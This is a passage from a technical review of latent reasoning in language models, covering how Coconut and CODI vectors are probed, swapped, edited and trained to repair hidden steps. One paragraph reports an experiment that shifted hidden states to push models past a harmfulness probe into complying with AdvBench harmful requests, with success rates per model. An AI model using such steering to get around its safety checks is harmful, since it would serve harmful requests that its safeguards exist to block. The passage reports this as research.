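Another way to locate an error would be to note when the model's provisional answer goes wrong. Zirui Li and colleagues collected provisional answers by cutting the latent reasoning short after each step and asking for an answer immediately. The share of questions solved rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off on CommonsenseQA, but on GSM8K it often kept rising, in several cases up to the sixth step.

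These curves count a question as solved from the first step at which the model gives the right answer, even if it gives a wrong one later, so they can never fall. They therefore don't show the accuracy the model would have if it always stopped at a given step. A model that keeps changing its answer to a five-option question also has several chances to be right by luck. Counting the questions that the model gets right at one step and wrong at the next would be more useful for finding errors.

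They then measured how strongly the model favors one provisional answer over the other, using yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. They ran the model several times on each question with some randomness and kept only the questions that received both answers. At every step, they recorded the probabilities of yes and no and used the smaller one as the score. A score of 0.5 means that the two answers are equally likely, and a score near 0 means that one of them has nearly all the probability.

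Two ways of measuring the support gave different results. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" strongly favoured one answer from the first step and changed little after that. A probe on the hidden states gave much higher scores, which fell clearly only at the last step. Zirui Li and colleagues conclude that the model's output leans towards one answer early, while its hidden states keep the alternative available until late. If they are right, a wrong provisional answer at step 2 would not yet count as a mistake.

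High probe scores at the early steps could mean that both answers are still open, or only that the probe can't yet predict which one the model will give. A probe that had learned nothing would give each answer a probability of 0.5 and so get the highest possible score. The probe's accuracy at each step would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Perturbing and swapping Coconut's vectors

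In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared changes to Coconut's five latent vectors with changes to written reasoning. They trained four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the models harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. A probe estimated from the hidden states whether a request was harmful, and the researchers tried to make the model comply by shifting the states just far enough to bring this estimate below a threshold. With Llama 3 8B, this worked in 50% of cases when they shifted the states of the written reasoning and in 5% when they shifted Coconut's vectors. With Llama 2 7B, the figures were 58% and 0%. The other two models resisted both changes fairly well, and for one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, the success rates were similar (11.9% for written reasoning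 and 9.6% for Coconut). In a similar experiment meant to give the models a happier personality, changing the written reasoning succeeded in 47% to 100% of cases, while changing Coconut's vectors had hardly any effect.

In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They gave a model one question but had it continue from the written reasoning or latent vectors for another.

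| Model | Written: accuracy before and after | Written: answers changed | Coconut: accuracy before and after | Coconut: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

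Reasoning about the wrong question made the model's answers much worse when it was in words, but had very little effect when it was in vectors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's vectors are placeholders and that the underlying model produces its answers without relying on them.

That conclusion is reasonable for these models and tasks. But the models had learned to use their vectors only on PrOntoQA, where the vectors aren't needed, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe found with smaller models. They had no particular reason to use them for general knowledge or harmful requests. The swap is also a harsher test of written reasoning, because a written solution may state which option is correct, and the model could copy it.

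The results differ for arithmetic, as they did in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests. When Aswal and colleagues removed all the latent vectors from GPT-2 models, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.7% to 7.7% with Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% with CODI, while accuracy on ProsQA hardly changed.

In models that handle images as well as text, *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that removing or replacing latent states often made only a minor difference. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects. Removing early latent vectors harmed performance, and moving a whole latent sequence from one question to another tended to transfer the first question's answer, more so than moving written reasoning did.

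### Redundant or irrelevant?

If zeroing a step doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored that step, or it may have the same information somewhere else. An ignored step needs no repair, but if the information is duplicated, correcting only one copy of a wrong number may not change the answer. The fifth vector of Liang and Pan's model, for example, contains a spare copy.

Changing one step and then all of them can help show whether the steps are redundant or irrelevant. On GSM8K, zeroing a single step usually changes a minority of answers, but removing every step reduced Coconut's accuracy by more than three quarters in Aswal and colleagues' test, which suggests that the steps are partly redundant. On ProsQA, removing every step made no difference, which suggests that the steps are irrelevant there.

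Jin and colleagues found further evidence for this by changing the puzzles themselves. In 405 ProsQA puzzles, they altered a single link so that the other of the two possible answers became correct. Among the puzzles it had originally solved, GPT-2 with written reasoning switched to the new answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 16.6% for Coconut and 3.8% for CODI. Coconut and CODI usually kept their answers when the facts changed, as they had when the vectors were changed. A model that was following the path through the puzzle should have switched to the new answer.

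Aswal and colleagues warn against concluding that unneeded vectors can't have any effect. A model may have several ways of solving a problem and fall back on another when one is gone. They looked for the directions within each vector to which the model's answers were most sensitive, and made the vector's component along those directions up to 100 times larger. On ProsQA, this changed Coconut's answers significantly more often than the same treatment of random directions, although removing those components altogether had preserved its accuracy. (Such extreme values are at least as artificial as zeros.)

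Their results also show that removing the vectors doesn't necessarily remove the reasoning. They trained a variant of Coconut that randomly revisits other stages of the training schedule, including ones with written steps. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 30.8% to 39.1% when they removed the vectors. The most likely explanation is that the model went back to writing out its working, since its training had continued to include written steps.

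### Texas and California

The experiments so far changed whole vectors, which is imprecise. The best-known example of a more precise change comes from an ordinary model that does several steps in one forward pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" without mentioning Texas.

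The researchers first built a second network that approximates part of the model's computation using 30 million components, called features. Each feature tends to respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Texas, and the researchers labelled the relevant ones by looking at the texts that activated them. They then traced how the features influenced each other. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened "Texas", as expected, but had little effect on the features for naming a capital.

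The researchers analysed the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. In the original Dallas sentence, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a change in the answer alone, because the new answer is the one that follows from the new intermediate step.

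Several things made this case manageable. The question has only two steps, and the intermediate result is a single well-known concept that the researchers knew in advance. They also had a huge set of labelled features to search and a matching sentence to supply the replacement. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into the rest of the computation.

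These conditions don't hold in general. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the results took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. It also describes how, when the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. A wrong 24 in the pencil problem might likewise be stored in separate parts, in which case someone replacing it with 28 would have to find and change each of them.

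Newer tools have made such swaps much easier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which assigns each token a direction in the model's hidden states. On average over 1,000 texts, moving a hidden state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" later. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each is in the hidden state and exchange the two amounts, leaving the rest unchanged, so they don't need a matching sentence to copy from.

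In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the unspoken "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changes the answers to several questions, so that the model gives Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency.

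Gurnee and colleagues also tested how reliably the swaps work in a simpler task, where the model silently picks an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. The new item started outside the model's ten most probable answers, and swapping it in moved it into the top five in 88% of trials. However, this task has no second step that must use the new item correctly. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token. Aswal and colleagues cite a case in which the lens suggested that a model was following a certain strategy, but changing the corresponding directions did not confirm this.

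### Changing an answer and correcting it

Replacing Texas with California made a correct answer wrong. This tests how the model works just as well as changing a wrong answer to a correct one would, but it does not show a repair. Flip rates have the same limitation because they count every changed answer, whether it went from right to wrong, wrong to right, or one wrong answer to another.

A flip rate, the share of answers that change after an intervention, is weak evidence of correction. Zhang and colleagues swapped Llama 3 8B's latent vectors with those from unrelated questions, which changed 17.9% of the answers but raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The swap must have corrected about as many answers as it spoiled.

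Jin and colleagues avoid this confusion by reporting separately how many correct answers survive an intervention. They also found that zeroing all of Coconut's vectors corrected 18.0% of the wrong answers on their two-option version of GSM8K. This is weak evidence that zeroing repairs the reasoning, because with only two options, any switch away from the wrong answer leads to the right one. If the model had to produce the number itself, an arbitrary disturbance would hardly ever change a wrong answer of 48 to the correct 56.

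Liang and Pan came closer to a real test with the swaps in their small CODI model, because they knew exactly what the new answer should be. Swaps at the second latent vector changed the answer in 91.0% of cases, but the model gave the answer that matched the new state in only 71.5%. In roughly one case in five, the answer changed to something else. The best position was the marker before the first vector, where the figures were 98.7% and 90.1%.

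These high success rates depended on a careful choice of problems. Liang and Pan paired problems that had the same last number but different intermediate values, so that anything else the replacement vector carried over would do less harm. In the pencil problem, a vector for 28 pencils left might come from a problem in which they sell at 3 each. If the vector also encoded the price, the model could answer 84. The Jacobian lens may avoid this because it changes one concept and leaves the rest of the state alone, but the user still has to know that the 24 should have been 28.

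## Correcting hidden steps at run time, with the model's weights unchanged

When a model is in use, there is no answer key to show that an intermediate result of 24 should have been 28. A method that corrects hidden steps therefore needs another signal to decide which way to move a vector. Researchers have tried similarity to written steps, vectors from similar problems, the model's own judgement of its answer, and how well the model can reproduce the question. These methods don't change the model's permanent weights, and most of them raise accuracy. But accuracy can also rise because a method keeps trying until it reaches a better answer, without finding and fixing a faulty step.

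### Do the vectors match written steps?

Chang and colleagues' *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* is the most direct attempt to edit the latent vectors of Coconut and CODI. The researchers trained Coconut and CODI versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with six latent vectors. They first checked whether the vectors matched written steps, using 1,000 GSM8K training problems. For each written step, they averaged the latent vectors that roughly corresponded to it and compared the average with the hidden state at the end of that step in a written solution.

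They then trained a linear map to predict the written-step state from the latent vectors, which raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. When they applied the logit lens to the averaged vectors, the most probable token matched the written step 38% of the time.

This is reasonable evidence of some resemblance, but it doesn't show that the vectors faithfully encode the steps. In the 8-billion-parameter models, each state has 4,096 numbers, so the map has about 17 million weights and could fit a few thousand pairs without finding any general rule. Chang and colleagues don't say whether they tested it on problems that weren't used to fit it. It would have been better to compare the predictions with steps from the wrong problems, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did with their lens readings, than with unmapped vectors.

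The next question was whether the vectors affect the answer:

| Change | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first vector | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early vector towards an answer-supporting one | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early vector to favour the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Swap in another problem's latent vectors | 2.5% | −0.05 |
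| Swap in another problem's written steps | 95.0% | −4.51 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the early vectors are "causal hubs", but the first row suggests that the vectors matter fairly little, since removing all six left about nine answers in ten unchanged. Keeping the first one prevented only 2.0 of the 10.7 points of change, slightly more than the 1.8 points expected if all six mattered equally. Aswal and colleagues found a larger effect with CODI and a Llama 3.2 model, where removing the vectors changed at least 27% of GSM8K answers (317 from right to wrong and 39 from wrong to right). Perhaps the larger models depend less on the vectors.

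The swaps are stronger evidence against the idea that these vectors hold the model's intermediate calculations. Vectors from another problem should contain the wrong numbers, yet swapping them in changed fewer answers than removing the vectors. We would expect this if the model mostly needs something in those positions and is little affected by what it is. Zhang and colleagues drew that conclusion from their own swaps with Coconut.

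Chang and colleagues claim that vectors transfer an answer better than text does, based on a "directional" score of 48.3% for vectors and 30.0% for text. They don't define this score precisely. If it counts only changed answers, vectors transferred the other problem's answer in 1.2% of all cases and text in 28.5%. If it counts any shift in probability towards the other answer, 48.3% is about what chance would produce.

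The two targeted edits changed more answers than removing every vector did. So shifting a vector in the right direction can have a strong effect, even if the vector normally contributes little.

### Five edits with small gains

Chang and colleagues turned these findings into three families of edits. The first uses the linear map to predict the written-step state that matches the average of the last two latent vectors, then rotates that average 15% of the way towards the prediction. This might make a blurred vector clearer. But if the vector holds 24, the map should predict the state for a written 24, so nothing in the edit would change the value to 28.

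The second family changes the second vector. One version finds the most similar training problem and rotates the vector 10% of the way towards that problem's final latent vector. For the pencils, the training problem might be about boxes of crayons, with different numbers. The other version, the gradient edit, calculates the small change to the vector that would most increase the probability of the correct answer.

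The third family of edits aims to keep the states regular. One edit mixes each state with the embeddings (input vectors) of the words to which the model assigns high probability at that point. The other uses a small network trained to give each state an "energy" that falls from the question to the answer, then adjusts each state slightly to lower its energy. The energy fell at every step in 99.0% of runs, but the network was trained to produce that pattern. The energy may only reflect how far along a state is, since Duraipandian and colleagues found that the step number accounts for much of the variation between vectors. A run heading for 48 also moves from question to answer, so its energy could fall just as steadily.

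These are the results on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B:

| Edit | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 62.1% |
| Linear map | 51.9% | 63.5% |
| Vector from a similar problem | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Gradient | 52.2% | 62.9% |
| Likely words | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| Energy | 51.4% | 62.6% |

Across all models and tests, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points. An accuracy of 62.1% on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even CODI's best gain, about 18 problems, is similar in size to the chance variation in a single score. This comparison somewhat overstates the role of chance, because both scores come from the same problems and some of the variation cancels out. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the edit fixed 18 problems and spoiled none, but a good one if it fixed 100 and spoiled 82. Chang and colleagues don't report these counts, repeated runs or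 error bars.

All 120 reported comparisons are positive, which would be very surprising if the edits did nothing, even though the comparisons share models and questions. The gains are also oddly uniform. An edit that changes a fifth of all answers would normally lower accuracy in some comparisons, so the edits in the accuracy tests were probably much weaker than those in the causal tests.

The gains reported for Coconut with Qwen3-8B may also be too high, because the researchers may have tuned their edits on the test problems. They say they chose the strength of each edit on a separate validation set, but the validation accuracies they list for this model are identical to the test accuracies. They reused the same settings for the other models and tests, which should limit any overstatement there.

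A more basic problem with the gradient edit is that its definition requires the correct answer. Chang and colleagues don't explain what replaces that answer when it is unknown. In the causal test, the edit made the target answer about 2.8 times as probable. If it had the same effect on ordinary test questions, accuracy should have risen by much more than 1.8 points. The accuracy tests most likely used a weaker substitute, but the gain is hard to interpret without knowing what that substitute was.

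All five edits change the same positions in every problem, whether the run is going well or badly, so nobody has to find an error first. *LatentWeave* (2026), which works with models that handle images, hypothesizes that late edits may leave earlier errors unresolved. Chang and colleagues' results give this little support, since the linear-map edit changes the last two vectors and did about as well as the edits to the second vector. However, the edits could also perform similarly if none of them repaired specific errors.

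### Choosing among several runs

A different approach is to leave the vectors alone, run the model several times and keep the most promising run. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) does this with Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model, which starts from a random state and so can give different answers on different runs.

They first compared the paths that the hidden states take over 32 loops. Among runs on the same problem, those that ended in right answers tended to follow similar paths, while those that ended in wrong answers were more scattered. They then trained a classifier to predict from the whole path whether the answer would be right, using several runs on each training problem, labelled only by the final answer. The classifier's AUROC was 0.987 on SVAMP, 0.884 on GSM8K, 0.807 on a set of programming tasks and 0.671 on CommonsenseQA.

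The SVAMP score is less impressive than it looks. Out of 1,000 test problems, the model got 486 right in all 20 runs, 454 wrong in all 20, and 60 right in some runs and wrong in others. A classifier that only recognised which problems the model could solve would score above 0.99, even if it couldn't tell a correct run from an incorrect one on the same problem.

To choose a run, the method scores all 20, picks one at random, and accepts it with probability

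$$\phi_i = e^{(r_i - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

where $r_i$ is that run's score, $r_{\max}$ is the best score and β controls how strict the choice is. If it rejects the run, it picks again. With β = 0.1, it would accept a run that scores 0.2 below the best one about 14% of the time. Du and colleagues avoid always taking the top run because the classifier makes mistakes, and a strict choice would exploit them.

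This raised accuracy from 32.6% to 38.5% on GSM8K, where a majority vote reached 33.3%. On SVAMP, accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 53.8%, but the highest possible score was 54.6%. The method must have chosen a right answer in about 52 of the 60 mixed problems, compared with about 31 for a single run. So the classifier can distinguish good runs from bad ones, at least on these problems.

Du and colleagues also present a theorem that bounds the loss in accuracy from using an imperfect classifier at $\sqrt{4\epsilon/\beta}$, where ε is the largest error in any score. For β = 0.1, the highest value they tested, the bound is uninformative unless every score is within 0.025 of the truth, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. The GSM8K classifier falls far short of that accuracy, getting 18% of runs wrong, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

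The method works best when the model's runs disagree. Reducing the loops from 32 to 16 increased the number of mixed problems in SVAMP from 60 to 136, and the method's accuracy gain on GSM8K from 5 points to 10. Extra loops make the runs more alike, including in their mistakes. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when every run is wrong.

The classifier also doesn't locate errors. It can make a prediction after any number of loops, and its predictions improve over the first few. But if a run ends at 48, it is labeled "wrong" from the first loop on, even if the first 20 loops were fine. A falling score would therefore predict failure, but the fault might lie earlier or later than the drop.

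Two of Du and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to judge a state halfway through. The model had to calculate (3 × 2) + 1 in one run and (8 − 2) + 2 in another, both with up to 64 loops. At loops 32 and 48, the most probable digit in both runs was 6, the correct intermediate result. By loop 64, the first run had reached the correct answer, 7, but the most probable digit in the second was still 6, with the correct answer, 8, in third place. At loop 48, it would have been difficult to tell which run was failing. The second run may just have been slow, without having made a wrong step.

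Scores for individual vectors would come closer to locating errors. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) scores each Coconut vector by continuing from it several times and counting the correct answers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) compares alternative vectors at the same step. Both train an extra scoring model. A sharp drop in the success rate between two vectors would suggest where to look for an error, but both papers use the scores to rank runs rather than repair them. *TrajSelector* (2025) addresses an easier problem because it scores the hidden states behind written steps, and the text shows where each step ends.

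### Checking whether the question is still there

Some errors begin with a misreading, such as removing 12 pencils instead of 8. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, use the question itself to catch this kind of error. For each question, their method works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and produces 16 latent vectors, each a blend of word embeddings.
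2. The same model tries to reproduce the question from these vectors.
3. The method measures how badly it does and adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the error. It repeats the cycle 16 times.
4. The adjusted model answers the original question in the ordinary way, writing out its reasoning.
5. The method resets the added weights before the next question.

The error to minimise is

$$-\sum_k \log P(q_k \mid E, q_{<k})$$

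where *E* stands for the 16 vectors, $q_k$ is a token of the question, and $q_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it. Many words are easy to guess from the words before them, but the 8 in "removes 8 pencils" isn't, so the vectors have to supply it.

This method leaves the weights unchanged only in a loose sense, because the model answers with temporarily different ones. It also doesn't correct a latent step in the sense used so far, since the 16 vectors are used to adjust the model, which then starts again from the question. In the pencil problem, the method might help the model retain the 8, but it would have no basis for flagging 36 − 8 = 24 as an error.

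Being able to reconstruct the question from the latent vectors isn't, in general, necessary for a correct answer, although Yuan and colleagues argue that it is. They accept that reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but argue that if the question can't be recovered, the vectors have lost information the task needs. Good reasoning often discards information that is no longer needed. Once a model has worked out that 28 pencils are left, it still needs the price but no longer needs the 3, the 12 and the 8. Liang and Pan's small CODI model likewise discarded early values once they no longer mattered. A reconstruction check makes most sense for vectors that are meant to represent the question, before the model starts solving it.

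The best-known result is on the 2024 AIME exams, where Qwen3-8B scored 56.7% with a method that passes latent states along unchecked and 73.3% with one that adjusts them. There are only 30 problems, so this is a rise from 17 solved to 22. The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The model solved 19, 22, 18 and 16 problems at the four rates tested, and the 73.3% comes from the best of these. The 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 gained two problems and one, respectively.

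Results on other tests make it more plausible that the method really helps. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a programming test rose from 75.7% to 83.3%, though on medical questions it stayed about the same (80.7% and 80.5%). Yuan and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights to reproduce the question without going through the latent vectors. With Qwen3-8B, this gave 40.4% accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48.0% for the full method, so the vectors seem to contribute.

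On AIME, the full method took about 1,170 seconds per problem, compared with 430 for the ordinary model. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the method with a trigonometry problem that the adjusted model solves more directly. Both versions reach the same answer, π, so the example doesn't show the method correcting an error.

### Letting the model mark its own work

*Seek in the Dark* (Hengli Li, Chenxi Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentSeek, a method for editing hidden states in ordinary models that write out their reasoning. The model first writes a solution and scores it between −1 and 0. If the score is too low, LatentSeek changes the last-layer hidden states that produced the opening part of the solution, for example the first 20%. The model then picks new words from the edited states, continues the solution from there and scores it again. Most problems take fewer than two rounds.

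With a single sampled solution, the update for each hidden state $z_t$ is

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + \eta\, R\, \nabla_{z_t} \log \pi(x_t \mid z_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the word the model chose there, $\pi$ is the probability it gave that word, *R* is the score and η sets the size of the change. Because *R* is never positive, the update makes the chosen word less likely, and more so when the score is worse. It contains no information about which word would be better. Every edited position also gets the same score, so if the solution went wrong at its tenth word, the first nine get pushed away from their words too.

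Editing raised average accuracy on GSM8K across five models from 73.4% to 83.3% with one prompt and from 61.6% to 77.2% with another. A good part of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. The second prompt asked for the answer in JSON. With it, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 15.3% of the problems before editing and 44.2% after, yet it solved 68.1% with the first prompt and no editing. The model could evidently solve many of these problems and most likely missed them because of the format. Gains were small for models that already scored high. With the first prompt, Qwen2.5-7B went from 88.9% to 90.1%, and the 14-billion-parameter version went from 92.0% to 92.5%.

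(The 88.9% also puts Chang and colleagues' results in perspective. Their edits brought Qwen3-8B with CODI to 63.5% on the same test, far below what an older and slightly smaller model achieves by writing out its steps.)

The model's score agreed with the answer key about 83% of the time. When Hengli Li and colleagues replaced it with a constant −1, average accuracy with the JSON prompt fell from 77.2% to 63.0%, close to the unedited model's. Adding random noise once to the hidden states didn't help either. They take these results as evidence that the score guides the edits in a useful direction.

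A simpler explanation is that LatentSeek also uses the score to decide when to stop, which neither control could do. A fairer comparison would add noise repeatedly and stop when the model gave the result a high score. The researchers' test with a score that was always correct supports this explanation. The score was 0 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so the test amounted to trying until the answer was right. This raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 80.2% to 90.2%, and on MATH-500, a harder set, from 57.8% to 75.5%. They describe this search as close to blind exploration. It shows that small changes often lead to a right answer, but the search needs a way to recognise it.

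The edited solutions sometimes begin with nonsense. In one example, the model had to add up a program's downloads over three months, and its original answer was 213. After editing, the solution began with garbled phrases but then correctly calculated 60 + 180 + 126 = 366. Hengli Li and colleagues suggest that the best reasoning for a language model may look quite different from human reasoning. In this example, though, the calculation is readable, and the garbled opening could just be a side effect of pushing the model away from the words it would otherwise have produced.

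### Moving a late result to an earlier layer

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, comes closer to repairing a specific failure. It studied how ordinary models complete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono without writing anything in between. The researchers selected cases where a model could do each step separately but failed to combine them.

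They read each hidden state by inserting it into a different prompt that made the model describe what the state represented. In 41% to 78% of the failed cases, depending on the model, they could read the correct intermediate result, such as John Lennon. They suspected that the model often reached this result too late. Looking up a fact may require early layers, which the computation has already passed by the time the model identifies Lennon. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate result first appeared around layer 9 when the answer was right and around layer 12 when it was wrong. The timing hardly differed in two Llama 2 models, so lateness can't explain all the failures.

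Back-patching copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and lets the model continue, so that it can use the early layers a second time. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

Unlike most attempts at correction, back-patching does not require anyone to supply the missing value, because it copies a state the model has already computed to a different place in the model. Earlier repairs for such questions inserted the intermediate result from outside, so the user had to know that it was Lennon.

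However, choosing the layers required the answer key. A model with 32 layers has about 500 possible pairs, and a question counted as fixed if any of them worked. Biran and colleagues report that all the originally correct answers stayed correct, but this only means that for each question, at least one pair did no harm. Using one pair for every question would probably fix fewer failures and spoil some right answers. They say that back-patching isn't yet a practical method, and that letting the model write out its steps would work far better if accuracy were the only goal.

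### Which task each method performs

| Method | Detects a failure | Locates the faulty step | Changes the outcome | Checks the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues' edits | No, edits every run | No, edits fixed positions | Slightly, 0.4 to 1.8 points | No |
| Latent Thinking Optimization | Yes, fairly well on arithmetic | No | Yes, by choosing another run | No |
| Test-time reconstruction | Looks for lost information, not for wrong answers | No | Yes, by adjusting the model and starting again | No |
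| LatentSeek | Yes, using the model's own score | No | Yes, by rewriting the opening | No |
| Back-patching | No, needs the answer key | Partly, when the intermediate result is readable | Yes, if someone chooses the right layers | Partly, by excluding some shortcuts |

The entry for back-patching in the last column refers to how Biran and colleagues chose their questions. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the song's title, or without the words "the performer of", because the model might have guessed Yoko Ono without first identifying Lennon. This makes a shortcut less likely, but they didn't check whether a repaired run would give a different spouse if the singer were different.

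The methods that work best at run time mostly work without locating the error. They generate a new attempt and use a score to decide whether to keep it, so their success depends on how good the score is and on whether the model ever produces a right answer. None of them can identify the faulty step in a wrong run, such as a subtraction, and change only that step.

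## Training models to keep or repair their hidden steps

Run-time methods must work with whatever hidden states a trained model produces. Researchers who control the training have more options. They can train a model to repair damaged states, tie its vectors to known steps, or teach it to write down part of its working. Some of these methods raise accuracy a lot, but most require training problems whose intermediate steps are already known.

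### Practising on damaged states

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* gives the clearest example of trained repair. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues trained small looped transformers on artificial arithmetic problems, each a list of equations. Some equations set a variable to a number, and others add, subtract or multiply earlier variables and keep the remainder after division by 23. The start of the pencil problem could be written as *a* = 3, *b* = 12, *c* = 8, *d* = *a* × *b* and *e* = *d* − *c*. The correct values are *d* = 13 and *e* = 5, the remainders of 36 and 28.

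The model should work out one level of equations per loop, starting with *a*, *b* and *c*, then *d*, then *e*. After every loop, training penalises a wrong value for any variable that should be solved by then, so *d* has to stay correct in later loops too. Between loops, the model converts its continuous state into discrete entries for the type of symbol, the variable, the operation and the value. The next loop starts from fresh vectors for those entries, which removes small errors just as choosing a word does.

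Discrete entries don't help if the model picks the wrong value, so during training, at each loop, the researchers randomly corrupt some of the values with a small probability. If they change *d* from 13 to 9 and the model carries on, it gets *e* = 1, and training penalises the error. The model can avoid this by checking *d* against *a* × *b* and recalculating it before continuing. The corruption leaves the variable names and operations unchanged, so the model still has the equations it needs for the repair.

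Altabaa and colleagues trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128, counting a problem as solved only if every value was right. Under this strict test, a model that got one value in a thousand wrong would solve about 97% of problems with 32 variables but only 88% of those with 128. Transformers that wrote out their steps were almost perfect up to 32 variables, but their accuracy fell rapidly beyond about 40. Looped models with continuous states and supervision at each loop did better, though their accuracy slowly declined as problems grew. Discrete states reduced this decline, and adding corruption made accuracy nearly perfect at every size.

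It is less clear how much of this is due to the corruption. Corruption brought no significant improvement when the looped block had two layers, but near-perfect results when it had four. The researchers suggest that a model needs the extra layers to check its earlier values before the next calculation. But their best model with corruption was larger than their best model without it (four layers and 384 numbers per state, against two layers and 256). One two-layer model trained without corruption, the best of several with different random seeds, scored 99.98% on the larger problems. Corruption evidently isn't necessary for high accuracy, though it may make good results more reliable from one training run to the next.

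The two-layer models may also have had less to gain from special training to repair wrong values. When the researchers analyzed how one of them works, they found that it calculates a result by fetching the values of the variables on the other side of the equation and combining them. If it does this for every equation in every loop, it would overwrite a wrong 9 with the correct 13 anyway, one loop late. The number of solved problems doesn't show how often a model repairs a wrong value, or whether it needed special training to do so.

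*LaDiR* (2025) uses milder damage. While training the network that turns written steps into vectors, it adds random noise to the vectors and swaps some of the input words. This should make the vectors less sensitive to noise, typing errors and changes of wording. It can help prevent small errors, but it doesn't train the model to detect a wrong step.

### Tying vectors to written steps

A value can be repaired only if the hidden state contains one. Coconut's staged training encourages this indirectly, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than half when Hao and colleagues skipped the stages. Staging makes the vectors more likely to do something useful, but it can't correct an error in a particular run.

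Training can fail even when it is done in stages. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) increased the number of latent steps in Coconut, with two vectors per step. Accuracy generally rose from one step to four, then fell to 12.5% at five. In the failed model, the vectors had become nearly identical and had drifted away from the region where the model represents words. When decoded with the logit lens, the vectors yielded mostly numbers and hardly any operators such as + or −.

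Wei and colleagues blame the collapse on too little guidance about what each step should contain. The missing operators are weak evidence for this, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe could rarely identify the operation from the vectors of working models either. The near-identical vectors are stronger evidence, though training that failed for some other reason could also produce them. Either way, such a model would be very hard to correct, because if every vector holds roughly the same information, there is no separate subtraction step to change.

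Their remedy, SIM-CoT, adds a second language model during training, called the decoder. It sees one latent step at a time, without the question, and has to write the matching step of the solution. For the pencils, it would have to produce "3 × 12 = 36" from the first latent step and "36 − 8 = 28" from the second. Training minimises

$$-\lambda_1 \sum_{k} \log p(s_k \mid z_k) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log p(a \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

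where $z_k$ is a latent step, $s_k$ is the written step it should match, *x* is the question, *a* is the answer, and the two λs are weights. The first term is the decoder's error. Training passes this error back to the main model, which therefore has to put the content of the written step into $z_k$. In use, the main model runs without the decoder, so it is as fast as before.

This supplies the requirement that was missing from Coconut and CODI. The results on GSM8K were:

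| Model | Method | Without SIM-CoT | With SIM-CoT | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
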